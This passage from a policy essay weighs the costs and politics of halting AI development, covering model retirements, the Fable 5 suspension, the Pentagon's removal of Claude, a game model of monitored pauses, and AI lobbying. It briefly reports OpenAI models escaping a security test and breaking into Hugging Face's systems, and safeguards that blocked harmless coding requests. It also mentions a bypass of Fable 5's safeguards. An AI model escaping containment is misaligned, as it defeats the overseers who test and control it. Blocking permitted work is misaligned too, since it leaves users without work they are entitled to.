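AI companies regularly retire old models, after which any program that calls them stops working properly. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He estimates that programmers made 82 per cent of these changes after the shutdown date. Two people who read a sample of the late changes classed 40 per cent as repairs and most of the rest as planned changes or tidying up.

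Most projects needed only small code changes, and the damage came from not making them in time. A program that only sent prompts to a model typically needed about six lines of new code, although one that used a specially trained version of the retired model needed nearly 700. Only 8 per cent of projects moved to a different supplier. Only 27 per cent of the changes made after a shutdown came within a month. Some programs failed without anyone noticing, including one for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

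Longer notice seems to help a great deal. Anthropic gave 60 to 76 days' notice before withdrawing three of its older models, and 86 to 97 per cent of the changes came too late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API service, and only about 13 per cent came too late. The longer notice may not explain the whole difference, because leaving that service required rewriting code, which may itself have made people plan ahead. Kim's sample also consists of public projects, some of them not in active use, and a bank would presumably respond faster than a hobbyist. Still, a government that wanted to withdraw a model could probably avoid much of the disruption by announcing the date well in advance.

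Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its strongest generally available model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the American government barred all foreign nationals from using it and its sister model, Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available throughout. The government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

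In Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, the head of an Indian security firm says that banks had to return to older testing tools and manual code reviews, so fixing a vulnerability would again take weeks instead of hours. But he also says the banks were still designing the systems that would have used the new models, so what they lost was a planned improvement. He offers no measurements.

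Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, measured Fable 5's effect on programmers by the share of their proposed code changes that became part of a project within a week. She followed 297 people who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, and never used Fable 5.

| Fable 5 users | Fable 5 available (9–12 June) | Suspended | Restored (2–15 July) |
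|---|---|---|---|
| Share of their changes naming Fable 5 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |

During the suspension, about three-quarters of the developers' changes named Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scores about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of coding ability. Projects accepted 1.4 percentage points more of the developers' work when they had Fable 5, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from –1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. The developers did not submit fewer changes during the suspension, although Hua had no good comparison group for that count.

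People may still have wanted Fable 5 despite the low figure for July. Anthropic capped its use under most subscriptions for the first week and then charged extra for it, and new safeguards blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

Hua's measure is also blunt. Projects had accepted over 90 per cent of these programmers' changes even before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample she examined, programmers had merged 95 per cent of the changes themselves, and 90 per cent had no approval from anybody else, so acceptance mostly shows that a programmer considered the job finished. The measure would not capture time saved or better code. The suspension also could not have revealed deep dependence on Fable 5 in particular, because nobody can reorganise a company around a model in three days.

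Her results for ordinary upgrades are more informative. She followed programmers through five switches to newer Anthropic models during 2026 and again found no rise in the share of accepted work. She attributes this to people mostly giving AI tasks that the older model could already do. If this holds more widely, a halt to model improvement would do many customers little harm in the short run, even if losing their current models would hurt. It may not hold for people working at the edge of what AI can do, such as security researchers.

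### Losing every model at once

The programmers who lost Fable 5 could turn to the next-best model immediately, so they lost only the difference between the two models, plus the cost of switching. Someone who loses all AI loses the difference between AI and whatever they can use instead, which can be far larger. We cannot estimate that loss simply by adding up the results of studies of single models. If losing any one of ten suppliers reduces a firm's output by 1 per cent, losing all ten could reduce it by much more than 10 per cent.

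If the insurer's supplier closed and a rival's model worked nearly as well, the insurer might struggle for a fortnight. With no model at all, its ten trained clerks could assess 150 of the 900 claims that arrive each day, so the backlog would grow by 750 a day. After four working weeks, 15,000 customers would be waiting. The company could rehire former clerks, but each year fewer of them would be available and fewer would remember the work.

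Customers can switch to another AI supplier only if it has enough spare computing power. A rival that can take on a few hundred thousand programmers might not have enough for every customer of the largest supplier. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT went down for several hours, and Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, failed the same day. TechCrunch's *AI apocalypse?* (2024) suggested that people locked out of ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, although it could not confirm this. Outages are usually short enough for people to wait, so we can learn little from them about the effects of a month without AI.

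Losing AI would in one respect be easier on firms if they all lost it at once. An insurer that lost AI alone would lose customers to faster competitors, but if every insurer lost it, none would have that advantage. Each company might therefore have less reason to fight a general withdrawal than a rule that applied only to itself. Customers waiting for their money would be worse off, though, and a government that had to answer to them might be too.

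No country has yet tested a general withdrawal of AI. Italy came closest in 2023, but its programmers had alternatives and few firms had reorganised their work around a chatbot. The removal studies therefore probably understate the losses from a general withdrawal in late 2026, and the gap would grow each year if fallback capacity is shrinking.

Some banks have begun to prepare for losing their AI agents. All the major American banks use them, in areas such as payments and wealth management, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several banks then reviewed "kill switches" that would disconnect a malfunctioning agent. Shutting one down can disrupt operations, so they are also testing backup processes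 for handling loans, detecting fraud and reviewing possible financial crime, according to one unnamed source. The banks are preparing for a faulty agent, a smaller problem than a government order to halt AI or the loss of every AI supplier, but a backup that could process loans without AI would work in those cases too.

These preparations suggest that shutting down agents would already cause trouble, and that firms can reduce it, but doing so is expensive. For the insurer, keeping 20 more trained clerks would raise its fallback capacity from a sixth to a half but double the department's wage bill. A competitor that saved the money could charge less, and in most years nothing would go wrong. Regulators could require every insurer to keep the same reserve, so that none was at a competitive disadvantage.

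### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers know that people can strike, refuse orders or withhold taxes. If AI takes over the work, institutions can carry on without people's cooperation and have less reason to care what they want.

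People could lose influence over the economy and the state without any AI rebelling. Each company replaces staff with AI because its competitors are doing so, and each government automates its offices to save money. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI companies might come to resemble some oil-rich states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and often give them little say. People would normally ask the government to correct economic problems, but wealthy AI companies could influence the government too. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent.

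The insurer with the backlog might still choose to stop using AI and accept the losses, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account, the people who want to stop would no longer have the power to make anyone do it. A decision to halt would then become less likely even if the losses from halting stayed the same.

Critics object that this leaves out how people would use the AI. If the systems do what their users want, voters and shareholders can use them to work out where current policies are leading and to organise resistance. People also keep their voting and property rights when they stop working. On this view, people would lose control only if the AI secretly pursued its own goals or a small group seized power, and both are familiar dangers that need no new theory.

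Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition can trap people who understand their situation perfectly well. A company that knows automation is weakening everyone's position may still go bankrupt if it alone refuses to automate. Good advice doesn't solve that problem, although AI might also make it easier to negotiate and enforce an agreement that does. The critics seem right that the outcome is far from inevitable. But their objection assumes that people will act while their votes and property still give them some influence, which is a reason not to delay the decision too long.

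Little of this dependence has developed yet. Most firms still employ people who remember how to work without AI. AI shares fell after the November 2026 midterm elections, which suggests that investors still think voters can restrain the industry.

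## Military reliance and fear of rival states

A defence ministry might oppose a halt because its analysts use AI every day, or because it expects a rival such as China to gain if its own country stops. A promise to keep every current model running would protect the analysts' tools but leave the fear of rivals in place, which makes that fear the bigger obstacle to a halt that leaves existing models in service. Proof that China had stopped too would remove the fear of falling behind, but if the halt also withdrew existing models, the ministry would still have to do their work by hand.

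### What armed forces use

The American military has used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) calls AI tools "essential" to the armed forces, which use them to plan operations, target weapons and analyse information.

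Much of this work goes through Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform run by the software company Palantir. Analysts use Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, which they feed into language models to look for possible targets, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. Officials have also used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

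The Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, already offered Google's Gemini when it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Reliance on the portal still seems shallow. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

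Official US strategy emphasises new models as well as existing ones. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House document subtitled "Winning the Race", urges the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to keep their lead. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that told the Pentagon to obtain the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A halt to training would defeat the purpose of that instruction.

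Much less is publicly known about China's military use of AI. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, an open model from Meta, to answer military questions. A year later it found Chinese military procurement notices that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. These reports show that the Chinese military is interested in language models, but they don't show how much it would lose without them.

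### The Pentagon tries to remove Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon set out to stop using Claude, the model it knew best. It wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later he declared the company a risk to national security.

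In orders of 27 February and 3 March, the government told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

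The Pentagon missed the deadline. In March the head of a security contractor had told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff put off switching, and others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. The department announced that it had stopped using Claude on 5 October, more than seven months after the order.

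Accounts of the final months differ. Michael said Maven had moved off Claude "months ago", but the BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven and said staff were still using it in late September, including in operations against Iran. Michael had a reason to present the change as a success, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors whose work the change disrupted.

Two accounts of how good the replacements were also differ, and neither includes measurements. An IT contractor told Military Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

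The programmers who lost Anthropic's Fable 5 in June switched to an older model almost immediately. The Pentagon took months because it had built prompts and workflows around Claude and had to certify their replacements for use on classified networks. It kept using Claude while it prepared to switch, so it never had to fight without a capable model. Its experience shows how slowly a military can change suppliers during a war, but gives little evidence of what it would lose if a halt removed every supplier.

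Michael has since called relying on a single model a mistake, because a sole supplier might fall behind the frontier and leave American forces with an inferior tool. A halt that every country observed would remove that risk, since no supplier could then pull ahead. The department now uses several models, which makes it easier to withdraw a dangerous one but doesn't reduce the military's dependence on AI.

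Anthropic's legal challenge is unfinished, and the courts have ruled both ways because the government relied on two different laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's declaration, which was made under a separate procurement law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

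Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

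Fear of China has become part of the case against the ban. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that excluding AI companies could weaken the United States in competition with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities.

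### The security dilemma

When a country arms to protect itself, its rival may feel threatened and arm in response, leaving both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can arise even when both governments want only to defend themselves, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to AI with a simple game. Two countries each choose whether to pause or to keep advancing. He assigns a value to each outcome for one of them:

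| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances, and its paused rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

A country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5 for pausing) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Without an enforceable agreement, both countries therefore race and get 1.0, although each would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause.

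The leading country could pause alone for a limited time. In Gan's example, it is six months ahead and could stop for 12 months before the other country caught up. But every month of that pause would shrink its lead, and a government that expected the lead would decide a war might refuse to give up any of it.

### How a pause could run out of time

Gan also asks how long two countries could maintain a joint pause. In his example, the leader and the follower both stop improving their models but continue to research safety and build data centres. The danger is that one of them secretly resumes improving its models.

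Suppose the follower does. It can make progress through its own research and by learning the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the time it needs to catch up is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but slows as there is less left to learn. That is why it takes 12 months to erase a six-month lead.

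The follower's research capacity keeps growing, however, because computing power doubles every six months in the example. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause has the same model as before but twice the research capacity, and catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though the capability gap is the same.

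The leader must discover the cheating within that time, which Gan calls the response window. He measures monitoring by the number of discoveries inspectors would make per month, on average, if the other side were cheating. With monitoring m and a window of w months, they catch the cheat in time with probability

1 − e^(−mw)

If the leader catches the follower breaking the halt, it resumes development and both countries get the racing value of 1.0. If it doesn't, the follower gets 3.2, compared with 2.5 for complying. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is therefore just enough to deter the follower. This requires the product of monitoring (m) and the length of the window (w) to equal 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

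Monitoring also costs money. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and in the example each unit of monitoring, equal to one discovery per month, costs it 27. So neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, discoveries per month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window: the shortest response window at which both countries would still agree to pause.

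| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Most either country will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 0.0556 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 |

The response window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would lose more from the monitoring than it gained from the pause.

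These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the leader can resume instantly, and that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. Changing one input at a time moves the date a great deal:

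| Change to the example | Last month in which a pause is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to resume | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

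The example assumes the follower has won once it passes the leader's paused model. Yet in Gan's own simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final stage of AI development first. If only that final stage mattered, the follower would gain no decisive advantage by cheating.

The monitoring standard may also be too weak for real governments. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a follower that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. A defence ministry that cared more about the worst case than the average might reject the agreement at the outset.

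The response window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so it would stay the same length if the agreement also stopped that growth. This strengthens the case for Barnett's proposal to track the production of new chips, and suggests that limiting new data centres could make a later pause cheaper and easier to verify.

Gan counts time from the start of the pause, so the analysis mainly shows why a long pause is hard to maintain and shows less about the effect of starting a pause late. If both countries raced at full speed before stopping, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to no less than 9.9. Waiting would therefore shorten the leader's response time by about two months at most, unless the follower also narrowed the gap in other ways.

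### Why armed forces might accept restraint

A pause is worth more to both countries if they think racing is dangerous. Gan assumes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both pause and 40 per cent if both race. If both governments thought the risk was 10 per cent either way, his formulas would give a critical window of about 49 months, and no agreement could begin with a window of 12 months. Evidence of danger that both governments accept could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections would.

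A pause can also be hard to enforce when a race would be extremely dangerous. In Gan's simulation, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 40 per cent in his game. At that level of risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart the race, even after catching the follower cheating, so the follower could cheat without fear of a response. An agreement in the simulation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, once safety research has made a race less deadly.

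Commanders also want systems that behave predictably. At a hearing in May, judges in the Anthropic case suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the company, was reason enough to exclude Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Concern about unpredictability could also make a military wary of more capable models that nobody fully understands. So far, that concern has led the Pentagon to change suppliers. In his January strategy, Hegseth said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend.

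Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the monitoring and controls needed to halt AI development would also help governments deal with terrorism and international instability. They expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, but that involvement could lead to a national project to win the AI race rather than a halt. They also describe a world in which countries slow each other's progress by threatening sabotage. Fear of rivals would then restrain development, but they consider the risk of war high.

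Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Under its successor, New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. These treaties let each side check the other's claims, unlike the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections. But Russia suspended participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

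AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons in some ways. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so a few hidden ones would have changed little, whereas one hidden cluster of chips might be enough to train a dangerous model. Inspectors could also learn how to steal a model or sabotage a data centre. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who attribute the rarity of arms control to this kind of exposure, but his own monitoring cost does not include it. Rivals accepted inspectors at their most sensitive sites under the START treaties, but they might not do so for AI.

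### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown in late September 2026, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promising never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* and the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. After meeting Trump that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters, "If we work with the president, we can win safely."

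Trump was negotiating with China at the same time. On 25 September, after his summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither arrangement limits what the two countries may build, but the incident channel could help a government find out whether alarming behaviour by a foreign AI system was an accident or an attack.

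On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). An intelligence chief is well placed to judge whether China is secretly advancing, but his agencies are also likely to use more capable models.

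## Lobbying, elections and the companies' own incentives

AI companies can influence a government's decision about a halt by paying lobbyists and funding election campaigns. They can also do so without spending anything if officials fear that restricting them would damage the economy. As the companies earn more, both kinds of influence should grow, and the companies should become less willing to stop because they would be giving up more. Evidence from 2026 only partly supports these expectations.

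### Two sources of business influence

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a bill would cost ten companies $1bn each and benefit 100 million households by $200 each. The households would gain twice what the companies lost. But raising the bill's chance of failing by one percentage point would be worth $10m to each company, while no household has much reason to spend even a day fighting for $200 when its effort won't change the outcome. If the companies grew until the bill would cost them $10bn each, that percentage point would be worth $100m to each.

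Companies also have influence that doesn't depend on lobbying, which political scientists call structural power. Charles Lindblom described it in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Governments in market economies need private firms to invest and hire but cannot order them to. If a policy makes investment less profitable, firms cut back, people lose their jobs and voters blame the government. Officials expect this and avoid such policies, so business gets much of what it wants without asking.

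AI companies have incentives of their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth is in the same shares. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that AI shares had produced nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains for the year around the time Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October.

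Revenue alone does not give a company structural power. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so a government that hurt it would put few people out of work directly. Officials have more reason to fear the effect on share prices and construction, but that effect is weaker locally. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). People who thought their livelihoods depended on the buildings would presumably have voted differently.

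### Federal lobbying since 2023

AI developers' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76m in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Neither spent much more than $1m in any quarter of 2025. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending from a year earlier, to $2.22m, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, to $3.53m, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024, $6m in 2025 and about the same in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

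Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on lobbying between July and September 2026. Their filings show about $2.2m, $2.1m and $1.5m respectively. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, gives a higher combined figure of $7.5m, up 61 per cent from a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in how the companies account for lobbying.

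Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9m in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Google regularly spends over $3m a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2m in every quarter since 2021 (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*). These companies develop or finance frontier AI, but they also lobby on app stores, tariffs and many other issues, so it is unclear how much of their lobbying spending concerns AI.

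These are tiny sums for companies of this size. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about one dollar on lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue. Its revenue grew more than thirteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, much faster than its lobbying. Olson's reasoning explains why the companies lobby more as they grow, but they could afford to spend a hundred times as much if they thought it would work.

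Barnett worries that AI companies could use their own models to shift public opinion in favour of continued development, and that this influence would not appear in lobbying disclosures. Barnett cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

Most of the industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees spent heavily on AI policy. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the information about the Brockmans' role comes from Stan.

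| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54m | Over $63m |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

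Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. Stan cites a lower total of $79m for all AI super PACs, from a tracker that counts spending on 68 House and Senate seats. Either total was much less than the $445m Elon Musk alone put into the election.

Leading the Future's candidates won more often mainly because it chose safer races. In the general election it spent about $10m, mostly on seats its candidates were likely to win anyway. Both networks had concentrated on the primaries, spending a combined $50.7m there. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

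The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8m against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15m supporting him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent opponent but did not gain an ally.

The network also lost support because of the victory. OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25m, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named publicly, said he would not give again.

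In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8m supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law, won House seats with help from Public First.

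Party label evidently mattered more than who had paid for the advertisements. Democrats did well across the country, and most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. The results therefore do not establish that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, although Alex Bores told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite" for a campaign. Graham's defeat does at least show that the money was not enough to save a candidate in a bad year, and opponents found her connection to data centres useful.

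### What the spending can and cannot show

A group that supports likely winners will have a high success rate even if it sways no voters. It may also support candidates who already agree with it, so their later votes in office don't show that the money persuaded them. Candidates sometimes also disagree with a group that helped them. Leading the Future spent over $2m on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation that the group's donors oppose.

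Lobbying disclosures have similar limits. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company may support or oppose a bill it lists in its filing, and that the sum spent doesn't show whether the company got what it wanted.

Spending can also have effects that election results don't show. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, argues in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* that the network wanted to frighten legislators out of taking up AI safety. A senator who decides against sponsoring a bill because of what happened to Bores will not appear in any count of wins and losses. If Haworth is right, the New York primary may have been worth $8m to the donors despite its result. At least some politicians, including the incoming members from California and Colorado, seem not to have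 been frightened.

Opponents of a new law also need fewer allies than its supporters do. A federal law has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, and a spokesman for Leading the Future has noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group could therefore lose most of its contested races and still have the 41 senators it needs to block a bill. This advantage would matter less if a president ordered a halt without waiting for Congress, as the government did when it restricted Fable 5 in June, because companies would then gain more by lobbying the president than by lobbying senators.

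Public First, a super PAC network that campaigned for AI safeguards, spent more than its rival. A supporter of regulation quoted by POGO is therefore wrong about the super PACs when complaining that "all of the money" opposes regulation. The complaint is close to the truth about stopping development, because neither network campaigned for a halt, and NDTV Profit describes both as enthusiastic about AI and funded largely by technology money.

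### What a company would give up by stopping

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9bn at the end of 2025 to about $47bn in late May 2026, according to R&D World (2026). In the third quarter it took in $16.96bn, compared with $10bn for OpenAI, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The gap is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. In September OpenAI told investors its run rate was about $50bn. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70bn that month, which is hard to reconcile with a $10bn quarter.

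OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9bn in the quarter, so it depends on investors who expect it to grow. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25tn and has postponed its stock-market listing to 2027. A pause might reduce its losses if training accounts for much of its spending and it can get out of its contracts for computing power. But a pause would make investors less certain that the company will grow.

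Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its initial public offering on 18 November 2026 and raised $81.3bn, the most any company has raised in a listing. The shares closed at $97.17 the next day, which valued the company at about $1.75tn, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The sale made thousands of its employees millionaires. Many now own shares that may lose value if development slows, and they are also the people best placed to notice that a model is dangerous.

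Shareholders in most companies can replace directors who sacrifice profit for safety, but Anthropic has weakened this power. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. Investors who dislike a pause can sell their shares but cannot force the founders to resume training.

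Investors can still make a pause expensive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors would pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public purpose, and an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* tells investors to watch whether safeguards delay new products. A lower share price makes it harder to recruit staff with shares and to raise money for chips.

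Anthropic's bills may be a stronger reason to continue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company must pay about $450bn for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is between $45bn and $64bn a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, these payments would take between two-thirds and nearly all of it. The company can therefore afford to stop growing only for a while, unless it can resell the computing power. It held $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing brought in about $79bn more, so a delay of some months should not threaten its survival, though a halt of several years might.

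AI company leaders may also oppose a halt out of conviction. Barnett thinks they are in those jobs partly because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI. They would probably oppose a halt even if they had no shares to lose.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

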